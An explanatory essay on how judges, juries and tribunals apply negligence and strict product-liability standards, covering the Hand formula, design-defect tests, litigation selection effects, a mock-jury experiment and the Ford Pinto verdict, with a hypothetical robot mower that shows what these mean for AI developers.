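# How Courts, Juries and Tribunals Apply Liability Standards, and What It Means for AI Developers

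## Fault, defect and the people who decide

Liability law determines when a person or firm that causes harm has to pay for it. Legislatures and higher courts write the rules, and adjudicators (judges, juries and tribunal members) apply them to particular cases. The formal standard is the test that a statute, a precedent or a judge's instruction to the jury lays down. The applied standard is the test that best explains how adjudicators actually decide. A firm that builds AI systems needs to know the applied standard, which may differ from the formal one, to estimate what a careless design will cost it. Claims about AI are recent, so much of the evidence about applied standards comes from older products and disputes.

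### Negligence and the price of a precaution

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant, the person who brings the suit, has to show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. The best-known attempt to make "reasonable" precise is the appeal judge's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier, drifted onto a tanker's propeller and sank. Her attendant had gone ashore the afternoon before and stayed away for twenty-one hours. Had he been aboard, he could have called on two nearby tugs with pumps in time to save her. Hand reasoned that an owner's duty to guard against such an accident depends on the probability of harm (P), the size of the loss if it happens (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent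 when B is less than P multiplied by L.

Suppose a robot lawnmower steers by camera and uses a neural network to recognise people and stop the blades. A heat sensor would add $40 to the cost of each mower. Without it, one mower in 10,000 will badly injure somebody, at a loss of $600,000. The probability of injury times the loss (P times L) is then $60 per mower, so a maker that leaves out the $40 sensor is negligent. If the sensor cost $80, the maker would owe the injured person nothing in negligence. P counts only the extra risk that leaving out the sensor creates, so if the sensor would prevent only half of these accidents, P times L drops to $30 and even the $40 sensor costs more than it saves.

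### Strict liability and what counts as a defect

Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. For products, the claimant usually still has to show a defect, meaning a flaw in the making, design or instructions that leaves the product less safe than the law requires. Most American courts took their wording from section 402A of a 1965 Restatement, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under that section, a seller is liable for harm caused by a defective product even after taking every possible care. The University of Iowa's *Products Liability*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a bottling plant with the best inspection system in the world, where one bottle in a million still slips through, and that bottle explodes and blinds a customer. The bottler is liable to the customer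 under strict liability but not in negligence.

In 1998 the American Law Institute replaced section 402A with its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, which sorts defects into three categories. The mower could have any of them. A unit that leaves the factory with a loose camera cable has a manufacturing defect, because it departs from the maker's own design. If every unit lacks a heat sensor and ought to have one, the mower has a design defect. If the camera works poorly at dusk and the manual doesn't mention it, the mower has a warning defect. A mistake by the neural network fits best under design, since every mower of the model runs the same network and will tend to make the same mistake.

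Liability for manufacturing defects is fully strict. In a 1994 case in Open Casebook's *Strict Liability and Product Liability*, a peanut jar shattered in Richard Welge's hand as he pushed the lid on, and the court explained that K-Mart would be liable for selling a defective jar even if the glassmaker had introduced the flaw. Design defects are harder to identify because there is no blueprint against which to check the design itself. Courts use two main tests for them.

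Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. A family that has read "stops for people" on the box will expect the mower to stop for a toddler lying in the grass, and the claimant can use that advertising as evidence of the expectation. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, usually by comparison with a feasible alternative. An adjudicator would compare the mower as sold with the same mower fitted with a heat sensor, taking into account the $40 cost, the drain on the battery and the false stops for cats.

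Risk-utility closely resembles weighing B against P times L, and many American lawyers regard it as negligence under another name. But the two can differ in what they assume the maker knew, which can matter a lot for machine learning. In a 1983 case about a man whose circular saw kicked back and cut off part of his thumb, New York's highest court based the test on a reasonable person who already knew of the design defect when the saw was made, regardless of what the manufacturer actually knew. A maker accused of negligence can reply that nobody could have foreseen the network mistaking a child in a striped shirt for a deckchair, but that reply is much weaker under the New York test. It regains some force under the 1998 Restatement, whose design test covers only foreseeable risks. In the saw case, the jury had already cleared the manufacturer of negligence, but the court still ordered a new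 trial on strict liability, partly because the saw left 53 degrees of its blade exposed where an industry standard allowed 45.

Product liability applies only to products, which the 1998 Restatement generally defines as tangible things. That definition covers a mower, but it is unclear whether it covers a chatbot on a website. If a court decides that software is a service, product liability does not apply, and the injured person can often rely only on negligence.

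### Who decides, and who has to explain

Juries are the main decision-makers in American negligence cases. *What Judges Tell Juries about Negligence* (Kelley and Wendt, 2002) counts 48 state constitutions that guarantee a jury in civil cases. The judge defines the standard, the jurors apply it, and the judge intervenes only if reasonable people could not reach the jurors' conclusion. Wisconsin's standard instruction, reproduced in CALI's *Negligence*, describes ordinary care as what "a reasonable person would use in similar circumstances" and adds that a reasonable person would recognise an unreasonable risk. It does not mention the Hand formula's burden, probability or loss (B, P and L). *On Determining Negligence* (Gilles, 2001) notes that appellate judges typically explain negligence in terms of costs and benefits, while jurors hear little more than "reasonable person". Kelley and Wendt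 list five rival theories of what that phrase means, including foreseeable danger, cost against benefit, and the moral values of the community.

Jurors do not normally explain their verdicts. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Trejo*, a Nevada suit over a sport utility vehicle whose roof crushed in a rollover and killed a passenger, the jury answered yes when asked whether the roof was defective in design and whether the defect caused the death, and it awarded $4.5 million. Those answers and the award are the only record of its reasoning. The jury then disbands, so another jury, as Kelley and Wendt note, can reach the opposite judgment on virtually identical conduct.

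In most countries outside the common-law tradition, and in American trials without a jury, professional judges decide and give written reasons. These reasons can still be poor. In the barge case, Hand complained that the trial judge had held one company responsible for an employee's negligence without stating the facts behind that conclusion, and Hand had to go back to the employee's testimony to find them. Consumer tribunals, which hear small claims cheaply and quickly, may include members who are not lawyers. They tend to give short reasons, if any, and many of their decisions are never made public. Who decides therefore limits what researchers can study, since a judgment can show which facts the judge thought worth mentioning, while a jury's verdict gives a yes or no and a sum of money.

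### How the applied standard comes apart from the formal one

Adjudicators may answer a different question from the one in the rule. Jaeger tested this in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025), in five experiments with 1,046 participants. They read simple negligence cases that described the cost of a precaution, the probability of harm and the size of the loss in plain language, then judged whether the defendant had acted unreasonably. Participants judged more harshly when the precaution cost less than the expected harm, as the formula predicts. But they also judged more harshly as the risk rose, and above all as the probability of harm rose, whether or not the precaution was worth its cost. This held for individuals and companies, for property damage and bodily injury, and even when Jaeger told participants what a cost-benefit analysis recommended.

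In the mower example, a one in 10,000 chance of a $600,000 injury and a one in 100 chance of a $6,000 injury both have an expected cost of $60, so the formula calls for the same precautions against each. Jaeger's results suggest that lay people would judge the maker more harshly for the frequent small injury. Jaeger interprets this pattern as partly Kantian, because people think it wrong to impose a significant risk on others who have not agreed to it, almost regardless of what avoiding it would cost. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* (Atiq, 2026) instead proposes to repair the formula. It argues that the usual practice of adding up everybody's costs and benefits is a mistake, and that reading the formula without it fits important jury verdicts better. On either account, a developer that budgets for safety by multiplying P and L weighs risks differently from a jury.

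A second source of departure is the burden of proof, which determines who loses if a fact is not shown. In civil cases the claimant normally has to show that a fact is more likely than not, a threshold called preponderance of the evidence. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court confirmed that threshold for product defects in *Tincher v. Omega Flex* (2014), an opinion on the Pennsylvania Courts website. This burden can make a strict rule lenient for defendants. Welge could not show where his jar had cracked, and neither could the experts on either side, but the appeal judges let the case go forward because a sound jar does not shatter when someone puts on the lid and nothing had happened to it at home. Judge Posner wrote that claimants do not have to rule out fanciful explanations. The workers in *Barnish v. KWI Building Co.* (2009) blamed an explosion at a particleboard factory on a spark detector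 that had failed to work. They lost without a trial because the fire had destroyed the detector, it had worked properly for more than ten years, and they had no other evidence of an original flaw. In both cases the question was whether the product had been defective when sold, and the outcome depended on how much the court would infer from the accident itself.

In *Trejo*, Ford wanted the Nevada jury to apply the risk-utility test instead of the consumer expectations test. The judges refused. They noted that both sides had already argued over an alternative design, a stronger roof for an extra $70 and 70 pounds, so Ford's instruction would in practice have changed only who had to prove the alternative. They thought this mattered because proving an alternative design takes expert witnesses, whose fees can exceed the value of a modest claim, and because the manufacturer often holds the information.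 Proof is even harder with a neural network, since the test results and camera recordings may be on the maker's own servers.

Adjudicators can also accept the standard and adjust the remedy. Under comparative fault, they divide responsibility by percentage among the parties, including the victim. Hand's court did something similar in the barge case, where the owner recovered all of its loss from the collision with the tanker but only two thirds of its loss from the sinking, because its own man should have been aboard. If a jury found the mower defective and assigned 40 percent of the fault to the parents, the verdict form would look the same whether the jurors had judged how closely the parents were watching their child, as they are supposed to, or had doubted that the mower was defective at all and settled on a reduced award.

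### Measuring the gap

One of the three main ways to find out which standard adjudicators apply is to code written decisions. Researchers read a few hundred, record the facts and reasons in each, and see which of them go with a win for the claimant. This works for judges and some tribunals but not for juries, and it captures only the reasons that adjudicators give. Jaeger suspects that people may not notice how much P sways them, in which case even an honest judge would leave it out.

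Win rates are easier to collect, and they exist for juries too, but they are distorted by a selection effect because decided cases are not a random sample of all disputes. If claimants win 60 percent of trials before one kind of adjudicator and 30 percent before another, that does not necessarily mean the first is more generous. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) presents the classic model of this effect.

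In their model every dispute sits on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct fell short of the legal standard. Past a threshold the claimant wins; below it the defendant does. Neither side knows exactly where its case sits, so each makes an estimate with some error and works out the claimant's chance of winning. Call the claimant's figure *q*₁ and the defendant's *q*₂. Let J be the damages, C the two sides' total cost of a trial and S their total cost of settling. The case goes to trial only if

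*q*₁ − *q*₂ > (C − S) / J

because otherwise some payment exists that both prefer to a trial. With damages of $100,000 and a trial that costs $20,000 more than a settlement, the two sides must differ by more than 20 percentage points.

*The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) explains how settlement determines which cases reach trial. If the claimant's estimate of the facts falls exactly on the threshold and the defendant's falls one standard deviation lower, the claimant sees a 50 percent chance of winning and the defendant puts that chance at 16 percent. They go to court because of the 34-point gap. If both estimates were two standard deviations lower, the sides would disagree about the facts by as much as before, but they would put the claimant's chances at 2.2 percent and 0.1 percent, and they would settle. Settlement therefore removes the clear cases on both sides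 of the threshold and leaves the close ones for trial.

Priest and Klein predicted from this that, as the parties' estimates become more accurate, claimants will win close to half of all trials whatever the legal standard, if both sides have equal amounts at stake. It would then be impossible to infer anything about the standard from win rates. Klerman and Lee conclude that this prediction has not held up well. Priest and Klein inferred a 99 percent settlement rate from a 1 percent trial rate, but judges dispose of many cases on motions before trial. The American settlement rate is closer to two thirds, and in other countries it is often 20 percent or lower, so real parties predict outcomes much less accurately than the 50 percent result requires.

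The more basic claim that tried cases are unrepresentative has held up, though the direction of the bias varies. In a study of medical malpractice files, expert reviewers judged whether each claim involved a real error. Only 10 percent of the claims with an error went to trial, compared with 23 percent of those without one. One explanation is that the side that knows more settles the cases it expects to lose. An AI developer with its own test records would be the better-informed side, so its trial record would make its conduct look better than it was. But in thirteenth-century private prosecutions, after judges had begun to take jury verdicts even in settled cases, juries found defendants guilty in 82 percent of the litigated cases and 37 percent of the settled ones. And a study of New York contingent-fee cases found almost no selection, since trial awards, discounted for the chance of losing,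 closely matched settlements.

Win rates therefore still carry some information, particularly in comparisons between adjudicators or over time, but they can mislead even about the direction of a legal change. Lee and Klerman (2016) note in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* that when the parties predict outcomes very accurately, a change in the law that favours claimants may lower the share of trials that claimants win.

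Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher chooses the cases and can change one fact at a time, but they are less realistic than trials. Jaeger's participants read a short, simple case and received B, P and L as settled facts. In a trial over the mower, the maker's expert and the family's expert would dispute all three, and some of the numbers might never become known. When every number is given, the burden of proof cannot affect the outcome. Experiments of this kind can therefore show jurors answering a different question from the one they were given, but they miss the cases that claimants lose for lack of evidence.

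## American design-defect suits since the 1960s

Until about 1960, Americans rarely sued over dangerous products. Then New Jersey's highest court made it easier to recover for breach of the warranty that the law implies in a sale, and California's, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, allowed people injured by defective products to sue in strict liability. The California judges wanted manufacturers to bear the cost of such injuries because injured people could not protect themselves. Section 402A, which the American Law Institute approved in 1964 and published the next year, spread the idea across the country. By 1998, however, the Institute had adopted a rule for designs and warnings that its own drafters described as a reasonableness test. In many states, therefore, an AI developer accused of selling a defective design would face a standard close to negligence, even if the claim were called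 strict liability.

### How a strict rule acquired a reasonableness test

The drafters of section 402A did not distinguish between kinds of defects. Some scholars believe they had only manufacturing defects in mind, but Cupp and Polage (2002), in *The Rhetoric of Strict Products Liability Versus Negligence*, find it more plausible that nobody was yet thinking in those categories. Most early suits concerned manufacturing flaws, and suits over deliberate design choices became common only in the early 1970s. Courts applied the existing consumer-expectations test to these design suits. That test came from the official comments to section 402A.

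That test works well for a jar that shatters in a customer's hand, because nobody expects it to shatter. But a verdict against a design condemns every unit the maker has sold, not just one jar, and here the test can give strange results. The maker of a machine with an exposed blade wins, even if a cheap guard would have prevented most of the injuries, because any user can see the blade. If the danger is hidden, the maker loses, however much effort went into making the machine safe. People also have no definite expectations about many products. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court accepted that a complex product may injure someone in a way that ordinary users have no view about.

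Many courts moved to the risk-utility test for designs, but most still insisted that they were not applying negligence. They usually explained that juries evaluate the product in strict liability cases and the manufacturer's conduct in negligence cases. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Manufacturers choose their designs deliberately, so a jury deciding whether a design was reasonable soon ends up deciding whether the manufacturer acted reasonably in choosing it.

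The other explanation, which New York's court gave in the circular saw case, was that strict liability treats a maker as if it had known of the danger all along. Two leading scholars, John Wade and Page Keeton, had separately proposed this rule around 1970. Cupp and Polage doubt that it often changes the result. If tyres burst at high speed, for example, the cause lies in physics that engineers have long understood. The law already holds makers to an expert's knowledge, so the maker should have foreseen the danger even without the rule. Unforeseeable risks arise mainly with drugs and toxic substances such as asbestos. The rule would make a difference in those cases, but most courts have backed away from it there as too harsh. Wade and Keeton later gave it up too. It survives in some places, including Montana, whose highest court held in 1997 that the maker of an inherently unsafe product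 is presumed to know its dangers.

Cases in which the maker could not have known of a danger might be more common with machine learning. Engineers cannot work out from known scientific laws which images a network will misread, so its errors are more like a drug's side effects than a tyre bursting. The outcome could then depend on whether the state's law assumes that the maker knew of the danger.

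Courts resisted negligence reasoning less in suits over warnings. A warning costs almost nothing to print, so a maker who is assumed to have known of a danger can hardly ever justify leaving one out, and liability becomes almost automatic. Most courts responded by judging warnings on what the maker could reasonably have known. Iowa's highest court conceded in 1994 that judges in such cases inevitably return to an analysis virtually identical to negligence. Scholars are still trying to distinguish strict liability from negligence in design cases, as Rothstein and Coleman (2022) do in *Differentiating Strict Products Liability's Cost-Benefit Analysis from Negligence*.

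### The fight over the alternative design

James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the law professors who drafted the 1998 Restatement, stopped trying to distinguish negligence from strict liability in design cases. Under their rule a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks and its omission leaves the product "not reasonably safe". They traced the rule to Hand's formula in the barge case and said it applies whichever name the claimant uses, calling the choice a "rhetorical preference".

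The claimant usually has to prove that an alternative design was available. For the robot mower, the claimant would need an engineer to show that a heat sensor would have worked when the mower was sold, and what it would have cost. The claimant doesn't need this proof if common experience points to a defect, the design breaks a safety statute or regulation, or the design is manifestly unreasonable.

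Henderson and Twerski presented the alternative-design requirement as a summary of existing law and counted 36 jurisdictions that supported it: 23 that expressly required an alternative design, ten whose risk-utility test implied one, and three whose version of consumer expectations implied one in most cases. Marshall Shapo, a products liability scholar, found between one and three decisions that clearly supported risk-utility as the sole or main test. In an article with 391 pages of state-by-state analysis, John Vargo found three states that required an alternative design. One member of the Institute, half in jest, compared reading the cases to a Rorschach test.

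Much of the disagreement is about how to classify courts that use the language of consumer expectations but weigh costs and benefits. In these courts, the formal standard differs from the one applied. Vargo listed ten states that used consumer expectations for designs. Connecticut's highest court rejected the alternative-design requirement in 1997, before the Restatement was final, after concluding from its own review of the cases that most states did not impose one. Nevada's judges similarly refused Ford's instruction in *Trejo*, and Pennsylvania has also declined to adopt the Restatement's 1998 rule. Tennessee's highest court keeps the consumer-expectations test but confines it to products that ordinary consumers know from everyday use, which would probably exclude much AI.

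### The turn toward defendants in the 1980s

Courts began to move away from positions that favoured claimants well before the Restatement did. *The Quiet Revolution in Products Liability* (Henderson and Eisenberg, 1990) dates the change to the early to mid-1980s, and the same two scholars followed it up in *Inside the Quiet Revolution in Products Liability* (1992). A few years later, Henderson was one of the two people who wrote the change into the Restatement. Cupp and Polage link the spread of the risk-utility test partly to the same reaction. That test gave manufacturers a chance to argue that a product was reasonably safe on balance, when a finding against the design could expose them to claims over every unit.

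It is harder to establish how far the turn changed what injured people received, because selection effects distort any count of who won. Suppose that in 1983 a state's judges make design claims harder to prove. For a year or two, lawyers keep bringing claims that would have succeeded under the old rule and lose them, so claimants win a smaller share of trials. Once both sides have learned the new rule, lawyers drop or settle those claims, and the win rate may return to roughly where it started. The figures would then show only a temporary dip, although the change in the law was permanent. The win rate could also fall without any change in the law, if insurers began settling earlier the cases they were most likely to lose.

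Comparing win rates in negligence and strict-liability claims has the same problem, so it can't reliably show whether the label matters. Claimants' lawyers choose the label, and in most states they can use both in one trial. When a lawyer relies on strict liability alone, it is likely because they found little evidence of carelessness or because the defendant is a shop that only resold the product. If such claims did badly, the reason could be the kind of case rather than the label.

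Insurance premiums partly avoid this difficulty because they reflect settlements as well as verdicts. According to *The Dimensions of the Product Liability Crisis* (1991), product liability premiums rose in the 1960s, when states were adopting strict liability, but grew most in the 1970s and somewhat less in the 1980s. The article attributes the growth to the doctrine of product defect and to cases about hazard warnings, rather than to the adoption of strict liability as such. This is good evidence that the name of the rule had little effect by itself, although premiums also respond to inflation and insurers' investment returns.

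### One accident under two names

Lawyers had made conflicting guesses about whether negligence or strict liability was the worse label for manufacturers before Cupp and Polage ran an experiment that changed only the label and kept the accident the same. In 1974 Paul Rheingold, who represented claimants, called negligence "hot" and strict liability "cold", reasoning that it is easier to win by showing that a company did something wrong than by showing a technical defect. Henderson and Twerski suspected that juries would occasionally be harder on a manufacturer under a strict-liability instruction. In 1996 Cupp served on the jury in a Santa Monica design-defect trial. The judge gave both instructions, but the jurors largely ignored the difference and discussed whether the manufacturer had acted reasonably.

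The experiment's 306 volunteers had just finished jury duty in two California counties. Each watched a video, at most about twenty minutes long, of a judge reading out the facts of an invented case. Fred Jones is mowing his lawn with a neighbour's petrol mower when a girl falls off her bicycle in the street. He leaves the engine running, walks over to help, slips on wet grass and loses most of his left thumb and part of a finger to the blade. A "deadman clutch", a bar that stops the engine when the user lets go, would have added $3 to the mower's $150 price. The manufacturer, Acme, had sold about 500,000 mowers without one, and about 500 people had suffered injuries that the clutch would have prevented.

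Some of the volunteers then heard the 1998 Restatement's design test with the word "negligent" added, and others heard it with a statement that the claimant did not have to prove negligence. Some also watched two lawyers argue the case in language that matched the version they had heard. Cupp was one of the lawyers, and both read from cue cards. A control group heard only the facts. Each volunteer decided alone whether Acme should pay Jones anything.

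| What the jurors heard | Jurors | Would award money |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 39 | 18% |
| Facts and strict-liability instruction | 75 | 49% |
| Facts and negligence instruction | 87 | 44% |
| Facts, strict-liability instruction and lawyers | 58 | 26% |
| Facts, negligence instruction and lawyers | 47 | 38% |

Cupp and Polage give most weight to the two groups that heard lawyers, because these came closest to a real trial. In those groups, Jones did better under the negligence wording, by 38 percent to 26. The difference comes from 18 jurors in one group and 15 in the other. It is not statistically significant, since a gap that wide would turn up about one time in six even if the wording made no difference. The jurors who heard the strict-liability case in full were significantly less willing to award money than all the other jurors combined, but most of those others had heard no lawyers,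 so the comparison mixes the effect of the wording with the effect of hearing lawyers.

Without lawyers' arguments, the order reverses and strict liability leads by five points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The arguments cut the strict-liability figure almost in half. Cupp and Polage report that the arguments also significantly reduced awards under negligence, but that looks like a mistake, because a drop from 44 to 38 percent could easily occur by chance in groups of this size.

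Among jurors who would pay Jones, the average award for pain and suffering was $49,750 in the negligence group and $27,571 in the strict-liability group. The gap fits Rheingold's idea that blame makes jurors generous, but the averages cover only 18 and 15 people, so a few large awards could have produced it. The average over all five groups was $54,893, more than either.

Ninety percent of all the jurors who voted to award nothing thought that Acme had not been negligent, and their votes closely matched what they personally felt was fair. Jurors' answers did not differ significantly when the questionnaire asked whether Acme was "negligent", whether it "acted unreasonably" and whether the mower was "not reasonably safe". They seem to have treated the three phrases as one question about fault. If so, strict-liability wording may hurt a claimant. Jones's lawyer told one group several times that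 fault did not matter, and jurors in that group were less likely to believe that Acme had been at fault.

The vote is also hard to reconcile with the Hand formula. One mower in 1,000 caused an injury that a $3 clutch would have prevented, so the clutch was worth adding if the average injury cost more than $3,000. Jones's medical bills alone came to $25,000. Having to restart the engine is a nuisance that counts against the clutch, but it would have to be a very large one to outweigh the injuries prevented. Most jurors in every group still sided with Acme. Hearing an instruction, under either name, made the largest difference in the table. It raised the share in Jones's favour from 18 percent to between 44 and 49 percent. The instructions listed things to consider, including the size of the risk, the advantages of each design and the effect on production costs, and that list helped Jones far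 more than either label did.

Real negligence juries often get no such list, as Wisconsin's instruction on ordinary care shows. They may hear nothing about the cost of precautions, while a jury deciding a supposedly strict design claim under the 1998 rule hears about it in detail. Cupp and Polage gave both groups the same list to isolate the effect of the label, so their experiment cannot measure this difference, which may be larger in practice than the label's effect. Kelley and Wendt collected and sorted the states' pattern instructions, the model texts judges use to instruct juries. They call their answers about how juries understand and apply these instructions tentative.

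*Must Torts Be Wrongs*, by Sanders, Kugler and colleagues, reports four studies of accidents between strangers in which a substantial percentage of people, varying with the situation, held someone liable who was not negligent. Some jurors would therefore be willing to apply a strict rule. But Cupp and Polage's jurors were deciding a case about a company's design choice, under a test that depends on what is reasonable, which may have led them to focus on fault. On the present evidence, the wording alone affects jurors only a little, and nothing suggests that "strict liability" helps a claimant more than "negligence" once the lawyers have argued the case.

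### What the label still changes

Labeling a claim strict liability or negligence has a more definite effect before the jury deliberates, because the label can determine whom the claimant can sue. In strict liability, most courts allow a suit against everyone in the chain of sale, including a shop that had no part in the design, whereas in negligence the claimant must show that each defendant acted unreasonably. The difference would matter to a company that sells an AI product built by another firm, provided the court accepts that the AI is a product.

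Whether a claim is brought in negligence or strict liability can also change the amount awarded. Many states restrict the use of comparative fault in strict-liability claims but not in negligence, and Nevada's highest court has ruled it out for strict liability. If a Nevada jury puts the loss at $500,000 and the victim's own carelessness at 40 percent, the victim would get $300,000 in negligence and $500,000 in strict liability. This gives claimants a good reason to plead strict liability even if Cupp and Polage are right that jurors respond more favorably to negligence claims.

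The label divides courts most openly when they consider evidence about technical standards. A technical standard is an agreed way of making or testing something, such as a rule for the strength of ladders, and manufacturers often tell juries that they complied with one. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, studied 107 reported cases and found that compliance is "almost never conclusive" and that failure to comply is rarely enough on its own to make a defendant liable. Negligence law has long followed this principle. In 1932 Hand, the judge in the barge case, held tug owners liable for not carrying radios that could have warned them of a storm. The industry had no custom of carrying radios, but Hand reasoned that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged".

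Pennsylvania's highest court confirmed in *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023) that a manufacturer in a strict-liability design case may not use compliance with industry standards or government regulations to show that its product was safe. The judges thought such evidence would turn the jury's attention from the product to the manufacturer's conduct. A jury deciding a negligence claim over the same accident could hear that evidence. Other courts allow it for some purposes. California admits evidence of industry custom in strict-liability cases to show, for example, whether an alternative design was feasible and what it would have cost, but not to prove that the maker was careful. A federal court in New York thought standards could help in design cases but were mostly irrelevant to manufacturing defects, where the product is compared only with the maker's own plans. This dispute suggests that strict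 liability and negligence are different tests.

Hurwitz and Lu's method limits how far their general finding can be relied on. They searched the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard", then read and summarised the cases with a research assistant. They did not code outcomes or calculate percentages, and they say that the collection is not comprehensive. ChatGPT then looked for further patterns in the summaries and wrote a first draft of the survey, which Hurwitz revised. "Almost never conclusive" is therefore a considered reading of many opinions, not a measured rate. It also describes what judges allow, since reported opinions mostly settle what a jury may hear and whether a case may proceed. The 107 cases would not show whether juries find a manufacturer's compliance very persuasive, or whether claimants' lawyers who expect that decide not to sue.

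Some legislatures have made exceptions that give compliance more weight. Michigan once protected the makers of federally approved drugs from nearly all such suits. Texas law presumes that a carmaker is not liable if it met federal safety standards, but in 2021 the state's highest court let a claimant overcome the presumption with evidence that one of those standards was inadequate. Federal law can also block a claim entirely. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a suit demanding a different safety design conflicted with a federal rule. Even without a statute, courts generally refuse to award punitive damages, money awarded as punishment, against defendants who met the relevant standards.

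Hurwitz and Lu expect existing AI frameworks, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to serve mainly as evidence and as support for expert witnesses. Courts respect a standard partly because it condenses long experience of accidents, and AI standards are too new for that. Claimants can still use them against a developer. In a suit over an aerial work platform, a federal appeals court let the claimant's expert rely on a safety standard issued after the machine was made, as evidence that a more stable design had been feasible. A company's departure from its own rules may also be evidence of negligence if it increased the risk, so a claimant could cite a developer's published testing policy if the developer skipped a test before a release.

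## The Ford Pinto and General Motors verdicts

Cupp and Polage told their jurors what a safety clutch would have cost Acme, but not whether anyone at Acme had weighed that cost against the injuries. Under the Hand formula, a company is supposed to make that comparison. Juries in two California cases, against Ford in 1978 and General Motors in 1999, heard evidence that the carmaker had done so. Each responded with what was then the largest product-liability award in American history. Scholars still disagree about whether the jurors were punishing the calculation itself or the indifference they thought it showed.

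### The Pinto's fuel tank

In May 1972 a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled in the middle lane of a California freeway, and a Ford Galaxie hit it from behind. The Pinto's fuel tank burst and fire filled the car. The driver, Lilly Gray, died a few days later. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns over his whole body. He and Gray's family sued Ford. The main official account of the evidence is the California Court of Appeal's opinion in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981).

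Ford wanted the Pinto to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and sell for no more than $2,000, and styling determined where the company put the fuel tank. The tank sat behind the rear axle with only nine or ten inches of crumple room, close to exposed bolt heads that could pierce it. In Ford's crash tests, the Pinto leaked fuel at 21 miles per hour. A rubber bladder inside the tank prevented leaks at that speed, and vehicles with the tank above the axle passed at 31 miles per hour. A reinforced rear, a smooth axle, a better bumper and more crumple room would have cost only $15.30 per car in total and protected the tank if a Ford Galaxie hit the car from behind at 34 to 38 miles per hour. The Galaxie that hit the Pinto in this case had slowed to between 28 and 37 miles per hour, according to evidence the appeal judges accepted.

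The appeal judges had little choice about accepting the plaintiffs' account, because judges who review a jury's verdict must read the evidence in favour of the side that won. Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, went back to the trial record for *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) and found that the appeal opinion leaves out Ford's main defence. Ford had argued that the Galaxie never slowed down and hit the Pinto at more than 50 miles per hour, and both sides had a great deal of evidence about the speed.

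The trial judge told the jurors little about how to weigh cost. On strict liability, he asked them only whether the Pinto had performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. He refused Ford's request to add a list of factors, including the price and feasibility of a safer design. The appeal judges saw no harm in the refusal. California's highest court had announced a risk-benefit test about two weeks before the case went to the jury, but that test was mainly meant to help claimants and put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Grimshaw also sued in negligence, where cost was relevant, but the evidence about what Ford had saved mattered mainly to his claim for punitive damages.

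### The memo the jury did not see

The best-known account is Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), a magazine article from shortly before the trial. It claimed that Ford had waited eight years to fix the car because an internal cost-benefit analysis, which put a dollar value on human life, had shown that the changes would cost more than they saved. The analysis was real. Two Ford employees, Grush and Saunby, estimated that better protection against fuel leaks would cost $11 on each of 12.5 million vehicles, or $137.5 million. They weighed this against losses of about $49.5 million, made up of 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each. A teaching handout from AGSM, an Australian business school, sets out these sums and concludes that they were why Ford left the Pinto unchanged.

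Schwartz showed that this reading is wrong on almost every point. Ford prepared the report in 1973, after the Pinto was on sale and after Gray's death, to persuade the federal road-safety agency not to adopt a stricter fuel-leak rule. The report dealt with rollovers, but the Pinto's problem was rear-end collisions. The 12.5 million vehicles were the cars and light trucks that all manufacturers sold in a year. The $200,000 was the agency's own estimate of what a death costs society, so the report did not compare the cost of repairs with the cost of lawsuits. It was a fairly ordinary regulatory cost-benefit analysis, much closer to the Hand formula than the legend suggests. Its conclusion did depend heavily on the value it placed on a life. With the other figures unchanged, the benefits would have matched the costs at about $690,000 per death.

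The jurors never saw it because the trial judge kept it out of evidence. They did see exhibit 125, a document Ford managers had discussed at a meeting in April 1971. It recommended delaying the addition of a protective "flak suit" or bladder, at $4 to $8 per car, from 1974 until 1976. The appeal judges put the saving from this delay at $20.9 million in their main text, but the extract in their footnote gives $10.9 million. That extract compares the cost of meeting an expected federal standard with the savings from waiting, and it contains no estimate of deaths or injuries. The jury heard the claim that Ford traded lives for money mainly from Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests. He testified that senior managers knew the tank was vulnerable and went ahead to save money, and that Ford did balance life and limb against profit.

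Schwartz did not think his corrections cleared Ford. He attributed the tank's location mostly to the need for boot space and to American custom, and he found the evidence about bladders contested. But a stronger bumper, a smooth axle housing and a reinforced rear would together have cost about $9. He thought it plausible that Ford had rejected them because of the cost, knowing that more people would die without them.

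### From $125 million to $3.5 million

The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.8 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. California allowed punitive damages for "malice", which its courts had extended to include conscious disregard of other people's safety. The claimant had to show that the defendant knew of the probable danger and deliberately failed to avoid it. A firm that estimates how many people a design will injure, and then keeps the design, has created written proof that it knew. In the mower example, the maker is not negligent for leaving out an $80 sensor that prevents $60 of expected harm. But if a child is hurt, the engineers' calculation becomes the claimant's best evidence that the maker knew of the danger.

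The appeal judges allowed punitive damages in such cases because a manufacturer that pays only compensation may find it cheaper to treat the payments as a business expense than to repair the defect. That argument is strongest when some victims never sue or recover less than they lost, because the company can then expect to pay less than the harm it causes.

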